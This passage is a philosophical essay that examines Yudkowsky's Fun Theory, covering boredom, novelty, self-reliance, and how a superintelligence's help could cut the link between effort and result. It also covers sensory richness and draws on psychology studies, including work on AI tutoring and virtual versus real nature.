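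Yudkowsky then describes a fear he calls unreasonable. He worries a little that understanding intelligence could make his own thinking seem repetitive. His example is a conscious chess program that finds every game fresh until it learns to watch its own code running and sees that it evaluates positions and sorts moves the same way every time. A reader of *Complex Novelty* similarly objected that, because every problem belongs to the class of "problems", solving one more might come to seem as dull as making one more table leg.

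Yudkowsky replies that a mind could exempt some levels of abstraction from boredom, or not look at them. His own definition of novelty offers a better reply. Roughly, something is novel if it has "a learnable element not yet covered by previous insights". Knowing that the next problem is a problem doesn't help anyone solve it, whereas having carved 162,328 table legs helps a great deal with carving the next one. You can make anything sound repetitive, but the description matters only if it leaves you with nothing to work out.

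### Editing boredom away

A civilisation that could redesign minds might prefer to get rid of boredom. The philosopher David Pearce expects technology to make it "neurochemically impossible", and Ziesche and Yampolskiy remark that someone altered this way would find even endless dishwashing fun.

Yudkowsky thinks removing boredom would destroy something valuable. *In Praise of Boredom* lists it with sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would most damage the future. His argument isn't that boredom is useful, since an AI that cared only about making paperclips would explore for a while, find the most efficient method, and then repeat it forever. Evolution may have given us boredom because exploring was useful, but we now want novelty for its own sake, much as people enjoy sex while using contraception. If that is right, removing boredom would stop us noticing that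 we lacked novelty without giving us any, just as a pill could stop you missing your children without reuniting you with them.

This only works for people who want novelty for its own sake. Several readers didn't, and one thought Peer's life might be delightful. Yudkowsky also accepts editing some feelings. Studies of twins suggest that people drift back to a level of happiness that is largely genetic, and in *Continuous Improvement* he would delete that tendency "without a qualm". He could defend treating boredom differently by saying that boredom is evidence about what you are doing, while the level of happiness you return to stays much the same whatever you do.

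The philosopher Bernard Williams took a similar view of boredom in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir that has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and she eventually refuses to take any more and dies. Williams thought her boredom was close to an accurate perception of how little she had left to engage with, so a drug that cured it would have left her just as disconnected.

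But Williams also thought that anyone who lived forever would end up like her. He argued that either your character stays the same, and eventually everything that could mean much to a person like you has already happened, or it changes so much that you have no reason to look forward to the life of the person you become.

Yudkowsky would agree about Elina, because three hundred years is too long to stay 42. Some people would dispute even that. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* pointed out that interest in old pleasures returns with time, and that eating strawberries every six months may stay enjoyable indefinitely.

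Fun theory relies on people changing, so Williams's second possibility is more of a threat to it. Yudkowsky doesn't mention Williams in *Continuous Improvement*, but he gives a partial answer. He can't imagine being a mind the size of a galaxy, but he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. If so, each version of him has a reason to carry on to the next, and there is never a day on which he should stop. This doesn't give him a reason today to want the galaxy-sized mind's life, which is what Williams was asking for. But it seems enough to keep someone from Elina's fate, since she had stopped wanting to live another day.

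### How many people want a life full of novelty

Another commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suspected that this was Yudkowsky's own idea of boredom rather than the human one, since plenty of people seem happy to keep winning the same way year after year as long as it brings them money and status. Someone else compared people who can play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with those who must have the newest Final Fantasy, and asked whether the second group should get a larger share of the universe's energy because their tastes take more energy to satisfy.

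Psychologists have asked people about something close to this. Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate's *A psychologically rich life* (2022) proposes a third kind of good life besides the happy and the meaningful, one marked by varied, interesting and perspective-changing experiences. Oishi and colleagues had earlier asked people in nine countries which of the three they would choose. According to Scientific American, 49.7% to 69.9% chose a happy life, depending on the country, 14.2% to 38.5% a meaningful one, and 6.7% (in Singapore) to 16.8% (in Germany) a psychologically rich one.

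They also asked Americans and Koreans what they most regretted and how their lives would have differed without it. Roughly 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. That suggests more interest in richness than the forced choice does, although people could give this answer without wanting richness most.

Few people, then, would put novelty first. Yudkowsky never says they should, so this isn't a serious problem for him. Someone who chose the happy life in the survey might still find the second year of making table legs unbearable.

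Using the survey to support him would be a mistake, though. The psychologist Todd Kashdan explains why in *Psychological Richness*, where he discusses a draft paper by critics who accuse the idea's supporters of moving from "some people value this" to "everyone would benefit from it". Kashdan describes a monk who has spent decades in a stone room, mostly content, and doubts that anyone knows whether a restless adventurer's life went better. Yudkowsky has to justify the same step when he turns his horror at Peer into a law about what everyone's life should contain.

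A psychologically rich life also isn't quite the same as one full of complex novelty, because the experiences that enrich it can be painful. Bereavement, for example, can change how someone sees the world far more than a Rubik's Cube does, but it wouldn't count as part of Fun Space. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) asked 158 students and then 435 adults how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month. People with psychologically rich lives reported more delight or thrill, but also more grief.

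### New to the learner and new to the world

The reader who compared random mathematics to table legs also worried that people may one day be able to copy insights directly from one brain to another. Learning that way would take no effort, and learning the slow way would mean pretending the fast way didn't exist. The reader argued that an insight would then be fun only if it were new to everybody, and that there might not be enough natural problems (ones nobody had invented just to provide a challenge) to supply such insights.

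How scarce natural problems are depends on whether people can share them. A civilisation of trillions would quickly run short if only the first person to solve a problem got anything out of it, but not if everyone who worked through it could learn the same lesson.

Yudkowsky's account of novelty implies that they can share. In the *31 Laws* he asks for experiences that teach you "something you didn't already know", and this can be something other people already know. His best example is a cube he found as a boy, from which he discovered parity and the other ideas long after other people had understood them. After months of work he gave up and borrowed a library book that explained how to solve it. (The method failed because someone had reassembled the cube in an impossible position.) The book could not spoil the puzzle for him until he opened it, just as the crossword answers spoil nothing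 while they are hidden.

Even people who know an answer can sometimes find something new in it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy give the example of Leonhard Euler, who knew Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, then about 2,000 years old, and found a different one. They call this "process fun", as opposed to the "novelty fun" of learning a fact for the first time. Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that if a superintelligence did all the science, people might get more out of trying to understand its results than out of trying to discover things before it did.

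The worry about copying insights is still a good one, but it is mainly about effort. A fact that arrives in your head in a second is new to you, but you lose the struggle to find it, whether it comes from a superintelligence or your neighbour.

Even if a superintelligence knew everything about Rubik's Cube, parity would be just as new to a child picking one up for the first time. But once the superintelligence has worked something out, no person can be the first to know it.

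## Living by one's own strength: when help cuts the link between effort and result

Even if nobody can be the first to know something, people can still do things for themselves. Yudkowsky recommends this in *Living By Your Own Strength* (22 December 2008), which is summarised in a community post, *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*. Hunter-gatherers made their own bows, baskets and flutes, whereas we depend on tools we couldn't make and don't understand. Civilisation needs specialists for now, but Yudkowsky doesn't think people have to keep relying more and more on things they understand less and less. With power to spare, they could treat life as a way of acquiring new strengths.

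In *31 Laws of Fun*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that imagined utopias keep offering people neater buttons that do less comprehensible things. He would rather ask what the inhabitants could do with their own brains and bodies, "or tools they understand how to build".

Strength here means at least three things. Competence is the ability to do something yourself. Understanding is knowing how your tools work, ideally well enough to build them. Control is the ability to affect how your own life turns out. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* concentrates on control. It describes living by your own strength as steering your own future, imperfectly, with some grasp of how your actions affect what happens.

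Competence, understanding and control are separate things, though a forager with a homemade bow seems to have all three. A concert violinist is extremely competent but usually couldn't build a violin. Someone can also understand a skill without being competent at it. One commenter on *Should you make stone tools?*, a half-joking LessWrong post, had spent at least 30 hours over a year trying to make arrowheads, with three different instructors, and had produced only rough triangles and rock dust. Yet the same person could explain very well how to do it, by planning backwards from the final blow, four to eight moves ahead. And anyone who owns a machine that reliably does what they tell it has a lot of control without needing either competence or understanding, and much more control than the forager had over whether her children survived.

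A superintelligence could damage one kind of strength without damaging the others. If it built machines that nobody could follow, people would lose understanding. If it did everything for them, they would lose competence through lack of practice. They could lose control even while still working hard and well.

### Bows, baskets and specialists

Yudkowsky's picture of the past is a little too simple, because few people can have made everything they used. A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength* objected that our ancestors already divided labour between men, women, children and slaves, and *Should you make stone tools?* assumes that some early toolmakers specialised. The division between men and women wasn't always strict, since in some foraging societies women hunted with bows and in others men gathered plants.

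The comparison with the present still holds. A forager who hadn't woven her own basket had probably watched somebody weave one and could have learned how, whereas you wouldn't learn how a phone works by watching somebody assemble one.

One could also object that nobody makes their own muscles or brain, as readers did when Yudkowsky discussed the footrace. He answered that a contest can be purer without being completely pure. The same answer works here, because you can depend on fewer things you don't understand even if you can never depend on none. But it doesn't settle how far to go. Somebody who whittles a flute with a steel knife still relies on a steelworks, and fun theory gives no particular reason either to accept the knife or to start from iron ore.

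Another reader defended specialists, arguing that a team of them would solve a crime faster than one person alone, and that most people would rather buy tools from someone who makes them perfectly and get on with their lives. This is a good argument when people are needed to solve crimes. In Yudkowsky's future, a machine would outperform the whole team, so people would no longer need to specialise to get the best results. But that doesn't give them a reason to make their own tools either, and many people want to use a tool without wanting to make it.

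In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a reply to the laws, the LessWrong contributor Alicorn (2012) sides with those people. She is good at some things and likes using tools to do them. She doesn't want to eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah while working out how to fire pottery so she can cook. If she had to whittle her own flute, she would sing until she became phenomenally bored. She doesn't mind other people living by their own strength, but she objects to anyone enforcing it.

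In the discussion, one commenter suggested that she was supposed to complete a singing quest "to gain access to flutes". Another replied that this still makes people do something else before they can do what they wanted, and that the best flute players might be poor singers. The first commenter then proposed giving flute players a flute at the start and letting them earn everything else by playing it. That seems much better, and it still rewards competence without requiring people to build their own tools.

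A milder version of Yudkowsky's proposal would let people keep the tools they already have and work only for new ones. One commenter suspected that Alicorn was reacting to the thought of losing what she was used to, since playing an ordinary flute instead of a better future one doesn't sound so bad. That is reasonable for flutes, but she would presumably feel differently about waiting for a future medicine.

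Competence itself is easier to defend. Someone Alicorn was chatting with said that the worst thing in her life, and in the lives of many people she knew, was the awareness that they weren't good at much, and Alicorn didn't dispute it. You can be good at something without being self-sufficient, so of the three kinds of strength, understanding your tools seems the easiest to do without. Yudkowsky's remark about buttons may appeal mainly to people who enjoy taking things apart.

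His preference for discovery over being told has a similar problem. According to the summary, he thinks finding something out for yourself is far more enjoyable than reading about it, but a reader replied that some people find both awful. A better reason to care about discovery is that it keeps people able to think. Matuschak, in *Do your own thinking*, quotes the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who said that when we read, someone else thinks for us. Schopenhauer believed that people who read almost all day gradually lose the ability to think on their own, like someone who always rides and forgets how to walk. He was complaining about scholars who did little else, so this isn't much of an argument against reading a book now and then, but it is more worrying if the book answers every question as soon as you think of it.

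### The million dollars

Yudkowsky describes help as another agent steering your future in roughly the direction you would steer it yourself. Human helpers can't do this very precisely, so they leave much of the steering to you. Parents are smarter than their small children, but they can't predict the future or manage a child's life in fine detail. Even so, some parents help so much that their children never become strong.

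*Free to Optimize* describes two dangers of having a helper much more powerful than you. Its help might be so strong that your choices no longer affect the result you care about, or you might trust it so completely that you stop trying.

Yudkowsky illustrates the loss of control with an AI whose goal is for you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250. You then earn the rest as you would have anyway. The example leaves open how much of this you did by your own strength.

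You contributed 99.975% of the $1,000,000, but you seem to have had no control over how much you ended up with. If you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have given you the full amount, so you would have had the same total whatever you did.

Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn your $999,750, so you end up with $1,999,750. Yudkowsky claims that this AI has helped you far more but interfered with you less, because every dollar you earned made you a dollar richer.

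The $250 is top-up help, which makes up whatever you fall short by. The outright million is flat help, which stays the same whatever you do. There are also schemes in between, such as covering half the shortfall. If e is what you earn and T is what you end up with, the three schemes work like this for anyone earning up to $1,000,000:

top-up: T = e + (1,000,000 − e) = 1,000,000

flat: T = e + 1,000,000

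half the shortfall: T = e + ½(1,000,000 − e) = 500,000 + ½e

| You earn | Total with top-up to $1,000,000 | Total with a flat $1,000,000 | Total with half the shortfall covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 | $700,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,875 |

The total is the same in every row of the top-up column. It has no counterfactual dependence on what you do, meaning that it would have been the same had you acted differently. In the flat column, each extra dollar you earn always raises your total by a dollar. If the help covers half the shortfall, each dollar you earn raises your total by fifty cents.

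You can therefore tell very little from the size of a gift about how much control it leaves a person. That depends on how the gift would have changed if the person had earned a different amount. Someone who earns $999,750 gets only $125 from the scheme that covers half the shortfall, yet the scheme halves the effect of all their work. The flat million is 8,000 times as large and doesn't reduce that effect.

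A commenter on *Free to Optimize* preferred to measure help by how much you would have made without the AI. By that measure, you made nearly all the money yourself, and the $250 is trivial. This is a good measure of your contribution but not of your control, since you could have earned almost everything you have and still had no influence over the total.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a related point about moral responsibility in 1969. Suppose you have the deciding vote on a committee, and someone has installed a device that would change your vote if you were about to vote the wrong way. You vote the right way for your own reasons, and the device does nothing. Frankfurt's cases suggest that you can deserve full credit for a decision even if you couldn't have changed the result. If he is right, top-up help needn't take away anyone's achievements. The person who earned $999,750 can still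 be proud of earning it, but would be mistaken to think that they had kept themselves from poverty.

Another commenter correctly pointed out that your choice still makes a great difference under top-up help, because you can have a working life with a small gift or an idle one with a fortune. The example therefore shows only a loss of control over money. An AI that topped up only your bank balance would leave you free to choose your work, your friends and where you live. To take away your control over your life in general, it would have to top up all the results you cared about, including your friendships and how well you played the violin.

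Help that tops people up to $1,000,000 makes no difference to anyone who earns more, so a person able to earn $3,000,000 keeps control over the last two million. Ordinary safety nets are tolerable partly because most people can hope to do better than the minimum. A superintelligence could set the minimum higher than anyone could reach unaided.

### Paying in advance

Yudkowsky's example also raises a famous puzzle about choice. If you do nothing after the AI has handed over the $250 and left, you will have $250, not $1,000,000, so your effort still seems to make all the difference.

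The reply depends on what you think about Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and gone. Two-boxers take both, because that gets them $1,000 more whatever is in the closed box. One-boxers take only the closed box, because people who do that end up rich.

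A two-boxer treats the AI's $250 as a small gift whose amount is already settled, so you end up with $250 if you earn nothing and $400,250 if you earn $400,000. A one-boxer, such as Yudkowsky, says that if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the full million. The table above shows the totals as a one-boxer would calculate them.

We can see what is wrong with top-up help without solving Newcomb's problem, which arises only if the AI pays in advance. Suppose instead that the AI waits until the end of the year, checks your bank balance and adds whatever is missing. It doesn't need to predict anything, and one-boxers and two-boxers agree that your work made no difference to the total. A superintelligence that stayed to look after people could easily help them this way.

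As with the footrace, Yudkowsky doesn't mind if physics has already settled the result. Your decisions are part of physics, so physics determines your future partly through them. But in the money example, another agent looks over the possible results and picks one before you can.

Yudkowsky then poses a harder case. The AI gives you $1,000,000 and you earn $999,750, exactly as with flat help, but the AI did this because it wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750. His defender of control accepts that this is as bad as the $250. The gift and your total are the same as with flat help, but only the AI that gives flat help has respected your control.

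This can sound absurd, as Yudkowsky admits, because it seems to make your happiness depend on the details of how an AI reaches its decisions. He has his sceptic ask how an AI could help anyone with preferences like that. He answers that we care only about results in some cases, but not in all. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI did it. But he does care whether he is steering his own life, and he thinks a benevolent AI should respect that preference even if it is complicated.

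A reader of *Free to Optimize* found a simpler way to put it. Instead of asking about the AI's algorithm, ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. With flat help, if you had earned only $400,000, the AI would still have given you $1,000,000. The AI with an exact target would have given you $1,599,750. A follow-up comment suggested comparing the difference in results with the difference in your actions. For the money example, this gives a simple measure of control:

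control = (T₂ − T₁) / (e₂ − e₁)

Here e₁ and e₂ are two amounts you might have earned, and T₁ and T₂ are the resulting totals. Control is 0 for top-up help, ½ when the AI covers half the shortfall, and 1 for flat help.

Put this way, the preference makes sense even without a theory of algorithms. Two employers might each pay a worker a $1,000 bonus. One gives everyone the same bonus, while the other adjusts bonuses so that everyone takes home the same total, however much they sold. The worker's payslip is identical in both cases, but a good salesperson would have reason to prefer the first employer, where selling more still raises their pay.

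Oddly, an AI that matched every dollar you earned with another would score 2 on this measure, meaning that you would have more control than if you lived without help. That seems right for some tools. A digger lets you move far more earth in an hour than a spade does, without seeming to take control of your life. But you may have no idea how it works. Control can therefore increase while understanding decreases, which is another reason to count them as separate kinds of strength.

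One reader compared this with government help, and was about 99% certain they would prefer fixed rules to an official who decided case by case what would be good for them. Fixed rules are more predictable, but a fixed rule can still be top-up help if it cuts someone's benefit by a dollar for every dollar they earn. Another reader proposed an unconditional income for everyone, which is flat help. Yudkowsky's suggestion, a world with better rules that stay the same for everyone, would also need rules under which effort made a difference.

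### Whether it matters that an agent is doing it

Yudkowsky describes the desire to live by one's own strength as a wish not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent". One reader suggested that this desire evolved because most of the agents that tried to steer our ancestors' lives were selfish, and people who didn't resist would have ended up as slave labour. If so, the desire may be misplaced when the agent is a benevolent superintelligence.

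Suppose a gardener's plot produces the same vegetables whether or not she plants, waters or weeds, because of some peculiarity of the soil. She has no one to resent, but she would probably still be disappointed to learn that ten years of careful gardening had made no difference. If so, part of people's dislike of top-up help has nothing to do with suspicion of whoever gives it.

But she might be disappointed only because she had been wrong. If she had known about the soil from the start, she could have sat in the sun or grown something more difficult. Lack of control seems worst when people are trying to affect something and can't. It may not be bad when they have never wanted to affect it, just as few of us mind that the sun rises without our help.

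The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky whether two people with identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun, depending on what would have happened if they had acted differently. Yudkowsky said they could, because he was using "fun" to mean eudaimonia and value, not a feeling. Ord thought that a strange use of the word, and it means the argument will convince only some people. Those who think nothing can be good or bad for you unless it affects your experience will conclude that secret top-up help does no harm, and that the gardener who never finds out about her soil has had ten good years.

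### Help that people rely on

If help will top you up to $1,000,000 however much you earn, you gain nothing by earning money except the enjoyment of earning it. So once people find out that help has cut the link between effort and result, they may well stop trying too.

But people can also stop trying when the link is intact. Yudkowsky's example is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. This is flat help, and every dollar the child earns is a real extra dollar. There is still plenty for the child to do, but the remaining reasons to do it may be too weak. (Yudkowsky adds that it depends partly on genes, and that not every overhelped child turns out this way.)

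A rough calculation shows why the reasons get weaker. Economists often assume that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so that doubling your wealth is always worth the same amount. Earning $999,750 on top of a gift of $1,000,000 is then worth ln(1.99975), or about 0.69. On top of $100,000,000, the same earnings are worth ln(1.0099975), or about 0.01. With the larger gift, the work adds the same amount to your bank balance but only about a seventieth as much to how well off you are. Flat help therefore preserves your control over what it provides, in this case money, but a large enough gift can make that control worth little.

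So Yudkowsky's larger gift leaves people more control than the smaller one, but that doesn't show a superintelligence could safely give people any fixed amount. One commenter thought that knowing the world's rules were easier than those of an independent life would remove all motivation to work. This reaction is presumably unusual, since most of us already live under much easier rules than our ancestors did.

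Yudkowsky objects to the helper hiding how much it will help, even where the deception would work. He also says that pretending you won't rescue people "didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke", who each chaired the US central bank. The helper could instead change people so that they keep trying even when they expect help, but he would rather change their surroundings first, and would alter people slowly if at all.

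Present-day AI gives some evidence about what reliable help does to people. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with their usual notes and textbooks, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of it meant to offer hints without giving away the answer. They then took an exam without any of these aids.

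In the practice sessions, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI help. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the group without AI.

The ordinary chatbot gave something like top-up help during practice, because it could supply whatever a student hadn't worked out. Many students seem to have let it do so, and missed the practice as a result. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because the researchers also gave the hint-giving version the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. The hint-giving version prevented the harm but didn't clearly improve exam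 results, even though students did far better with it during practice.

The exam measured competence, while Wu and colleagues (2025) studied motivation in *Human-generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation*. In four online experiments, 3,562 participants did tasks such as writing and brainstorming. Some did their first task with AI and then a different task alone, and others worked alone throughout. AI improved the work people did with it, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next task. People who switched from AI help to working alone reported, on average, an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom.

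These participants lost interest in a task for which they had no help, perhaps because ordinary work seems dull after easy work. The child with the trust fund, by contrast, stops trying because help will always be there. The tasks were also short and someone else chose them, so the results are weak evidence of how people would feel after years of help with things they loved.

It is also debatable how much a lower score on an unaided exam would matter in Yudkowsky's future. Schools take the chatbot away because students will sometimes have to manage without one. A benevolent superintelligence might never go away, and then nobody would need the lost skill, just as few people now need to know how to make an arrowhead. Yudkowsky would still count it as a loss, because he wants people to grow stronger for its own sake. Someone who wanted only the right answers would not count it as a loss, and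 would have less reason to worry about the Turkish students than about the chatbot's mistakes.

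## Sensory richness: engaging the body and the senses

A programmer who works on hard problems, keeps learning and writes her own tools has plenty of challenge, novelty and strength, but may still spend the whole day looking at letters on a screen. In *Sensual Experience*, posted on 21 December 2008, Yudkowsky considers what she is missing.

Yudkowsky compares two ways of running from a tiger. In a computer game, you press the W key while a picture of a hungry tiger bounds along behind you. On the savanna, you run on your own legs, gasping, with the sun on your shoulders and the grass brushing your shins. The living tiger also matters more because it could kill you, but he sets that aside and considers only how the two experiences feel. You could still feel the sun, the grass and the effort of running if there were no tiger.

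### Bandwidth and format

Yudkowsky thinks running from a living tiger engages far more of your brain than running from one in a computer game. He doesn't think the real world has some special quality that simulations lack, since a computer screen is as real as a tiger. But the tiger in the game is much simpler than a living one, and you can interact with it in fewer ways. The game also has a low bandwidth, meaning that little information passes between it and you, whereas actual running fills your whole field of vision with motion and sends you signals from your skin, muscles and joints. The information from a screen is also in the wrong format, because it shows movement without the depth you see with two eyes or the sense of motion from your inner ear.

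On this account, a good enough simulation would feel as rich as the savanna, and Yudkowsky expects that technology could produce one. His objection to a convincing chatbot spouse must therefore rest on something other than how the experience feels.

Bandwidth also differs from intensity. If you could be having any one of k equally likely sensations, finding out which one gives you this much information:

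information = log₂ k bits

A thousand possible flavours give about 10 bits of information. A single sensation that never changes gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, however strong it is, so a wirehead's constant bliss has no richness. Yudkowsky similarly complains that the sex organs send a strong signal but a less complicated one than the taste buds do. Readers replied that much of the variety in food comes from the nose, and that good sex involves all the senses. Even if both replies are right, a signal can be strong without being complicated.

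More information isn't always better, though. Random static carries more information than a film of a forest, but few people would watch it for fun. The number of active brain cells is also a poor measure, since a seizure involves a great many. The bandwidth account helps explain why pressing a key feels unsatisfying, but it doesn't give a superintelligence a quantity to maximise.

Some richness isn't sensory. *Rough and Smooth*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, distinguishes "rough" experiences, which contain information on many levels, from "smooth" ones, which usually contain it on only one. Live music is rougher than recorded music. A book is rougher than a review of it because the review leaves out the author's odd word choices, though reading the book doesn't engage the senses any more than reading the review does.

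### Programming without the wind

Yudkowsky has felt the exhilaration of getting a program to work on the dozenth try, and he doubts that a random moment on a motorcycle feels better. Yet when he succeeds at programming, "there's no wind on my face". He attributes this to evolution, since our ancestors never wrote code and we have to understand it with general, abstract abilities. If they had been programming since their lineage split from that of mice, he argues, we would have brain areas for it, and it would feel more like riding a motorcycle.

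He suggests that something smart enough to rewrite human brains without breaking them could still fix this by giving people new high-bandwidth senses, with new brain areas to process them, and new limbs they could control in fine detail. His example is a paralysed patient who learned to move a computer cursor through a brain implant. The patient at first tried to move his arm, but eventually moved the cursor directly. When someone asked what this felt like, he said it didn't feel like anything. The story is good evidence that a brain can learn to use a new limb, but it doesn't show that the new limb makes experience richer.

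Some people seem to have improvised a new sense without surgery. One reader developed a feel for the structure of code through practice, but compared it to reading a good description of driving a motorcycle. Another recalled that when students explained a mathematical idea, the physicist Richard Feynman would picture a shape and add a part to it, such as a squiggly tail, for each new concept, so that he could see at once when something didn't fit.

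### Potato chips

Yudkowsky also warns, "Sensual experience too easily renders a task involving." Taste helped our ancestors learn what to eat, but food companies can now make things taste good whether or not they are good for us. He guesses that some people have eaten 162,329 potato chips, as many as the table legs Peer had carved, which would take seven or eight a day for sixty years. Eating chips involves even less novelty and challenge than carving table legs, but people keep doing it without an exoself to make them.

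A reader objected that a chip takes much less time and thought than a table leg, so it involves less mindless repetition overall. That is true, but Yudkowsky's point is that a strong sensation can hold people's interest in something that has nothing else to offer. This complicates his own proposal, because a new sense for programming would make pointless programming more absorbing as well as good programming. He ends the post by quoting an old online chat in which somebody wanted a sense for regular expressions (the patterns programmers use to search text), as a reminder that perhaps not everything should be a sensual experience.

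He doesn't want to abolish taste. Keeping our original senses preserves our connection to our memories, and he is wary of simplifying what people enjoy because a mind could easily be reduced to a pleasure centre.

### Forests and headsets

*An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart* (Browning, Shipley and colleagues, 2020) combined six small experiments in which people visited a natural place or saw the same or a very similar place on a screen or headset. Positive mood improved in the real places but tended to fall during the simulations. The difference was large (g = 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20, with values above 0.8 considered large). One reason may be that headsets can cause nausea and dizziness, which affected 19 of the 26 participants in one of the experiments.

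A newer trial matched the two conditions more closely. In *Spending time in a forest vs. a virtual forest simulation*, Kühn, Lederer and colleagues (2026) studied 48 adults who had scored as highly sensitive on a questionnaire. Nearly all of them spent 40 minutes in a forest near Freiburg and, a week earlier or later, 40 minutes in a seminar room that smelled of spruce oil, with a headset that played a 360-degree video of the same forest and recorded sounds. On a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), they rated the change in how they felt at 1.94 after the forest and 0.33 after the simulation. Their anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 11.6 points in the forest and 3.2 in the simulation.

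In interviews, participants missed touching moss and bark, moving around and feeling fresh air on their skin. One said that in the real forest "my body is participating". Yudkowsky's account would predict this. But the video was a six-and-a-half-minute loop, the headset was heavy, and a few people panicked. Everyone also knew which forest was real, and one participant called the simulation a "lie". Some of the difference may therefore come from poor equipment or a dislike of fakes.

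Other evidence suggests that recordings of nature relieve stress just as well as actual nature. In *The effects of digital nature and actual nature on stress reduction*, Fan and Baharum (2024) combined ten studies with 886 participants and found almost no difference between the two (standardised difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.12). More immersive technology didn't change the result.

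Perhaps it takes less to calm people down than to liven them up. Browning and colleagues measured positive mood partly by asking how alert, active and excited people felt. For negative feelings, such as nervousness and distress, they found little difference between real and simulated places. But the Freiburg trial doesn't fit this explanation, because the forest also did much more to reduce anxiety. Fun is closer to excitement than to calm, so the results for positive mood are more relevant here.

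Experiments that compare one simulation with another are a better test of bandwidth, because every version is simulated. The Max Planck Society's *Virtual forest bathing alleviates stress* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 130 people looked at stressful images and then experienced a virtual forest. Mood improved more with sights, sounds and scent together than with any one of them alone. In *Comparison between three different delivery technologies of virtual nature on psychological state*, Kari, Ojala and colleagues (2024) showed 62 people the same forest for 15 minutes on a large television, in a headset, and on the four walls of a room. People felt more restored and more energetic after the headset or the room than after the television. The headset did no better than the room, although only the headset showed the ground and the sky. So more bandwidth seems to help, but perhaps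 only up to a point.

The evidence on attention is weaker. According to attention restoration theory, natural places hold our interest without effort, so tired concentration can recover. Mangan (2026), in *Operational drift*, cites a review of 80 experiments that found only small average benefits for thinking, with no effect in 35% of results. Only 29% of the studies had deliberately tired people out first. Mangan argues that researchers can't show recovery unless they have first checked that people were impaired.

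Chou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Virtual Reality–Based Natural Environment Intervention on Attention and Mood*, randomly assigned 120 older adults in Taipei to spend 20 minutes in a park, in a virtual version of it, or in an urban area. Positive mood improved more in the parks than in the urban area, by 3.9 points in the real park and 2.8 in the virtual one. On a test of remembering digits, the virtual group improved by one point more than the urban group (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.80), while the real park had no significant effect on attention. It would be surprising if the virtual park were better for attention than the real one, and the result may be due to chance, because Chou and colleagues didn't correct for making several comparisons or test the difference between the two parks.

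People can also feel more attentive when they aren't. In *Differential effects of simulated restorative environments on subjective and objective attentional outcomes* (2026), Ricciardi, Tinella and colleagues showed 88 people a ten-minute video of a forest, the Musée d'Orsay or an office. Those who saw the forest or the museum rated their attention more highly than those who saw the office, but did no better on tests of it.

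Most of these sessions lasted between five and forty minutes. They support the claim that richer surroundings often make people feel better for a while, but they can't show how a lifetime at a screen affects someone.

### Mathematicians, blind people and meditators

A mathematician can be happily absorbed for hours with only a pencil and paper. Interaction may matter more than sensation. One reader of *Sensual Experience* found programming more engaging than mathematics because you can run a program and see your mistakes. Another replied that proof assistants, which check each step of a proof, make mathematics engaging in the same way, and even addictive. This fits the finding that flow depends on how closely results are tied to your actions.

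Yudkowsky can accept all this, since he never claims that programming is less enjoyable than motorcycling. His condition is more plausible as a requirement on a whole life than on every activity in it, because the mathematician can still engage the body and senses outside work, for example by swimming.

The bandwidth account need not imply that blind or deaf people have worse lives, because the number of senses a person has doesn't determine how much of their brain is engaged. If it did imply this, that would be a serious objection. In people who have been blind from an early age, areas that normally process sight respond to touch and sound. Hardly anyone feels deprived by being unable to navigate by echoes, as bats do. A reader made a similar point in a discussion of ageing, suggesting that disabled people may be as untroubled by what they can't do as most of us are by not being knitting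 prodigies.

Yudkowsky's idea of format is more useful here than bandwidth. Better graphics would not help a blind player, but a forest offers plenty to hear, smell and touch. A superintelligence that wanted to enrich people's lives would therefore have to start from the senses each person has. It could offer new ones, including sight, without assuming that everyone wants them.

Some meditators are a harder case because they find bliss by shutting sensation out. Jhana is a Buddhist practice of concentrating so intensely on one thing, such as the breath, that much of ordinary experience fades. *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, a study that compares jhana with speaking in tongues, describes practitioners who feel rapturous joy, especially in the early phases, as they become less sensitive to ordinary sensations. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation*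 lists this dampening of the senses among what helps meditators reach jhana. Some meditators think a metronome would be blissful to anyone who could concentrate on it hard enough.

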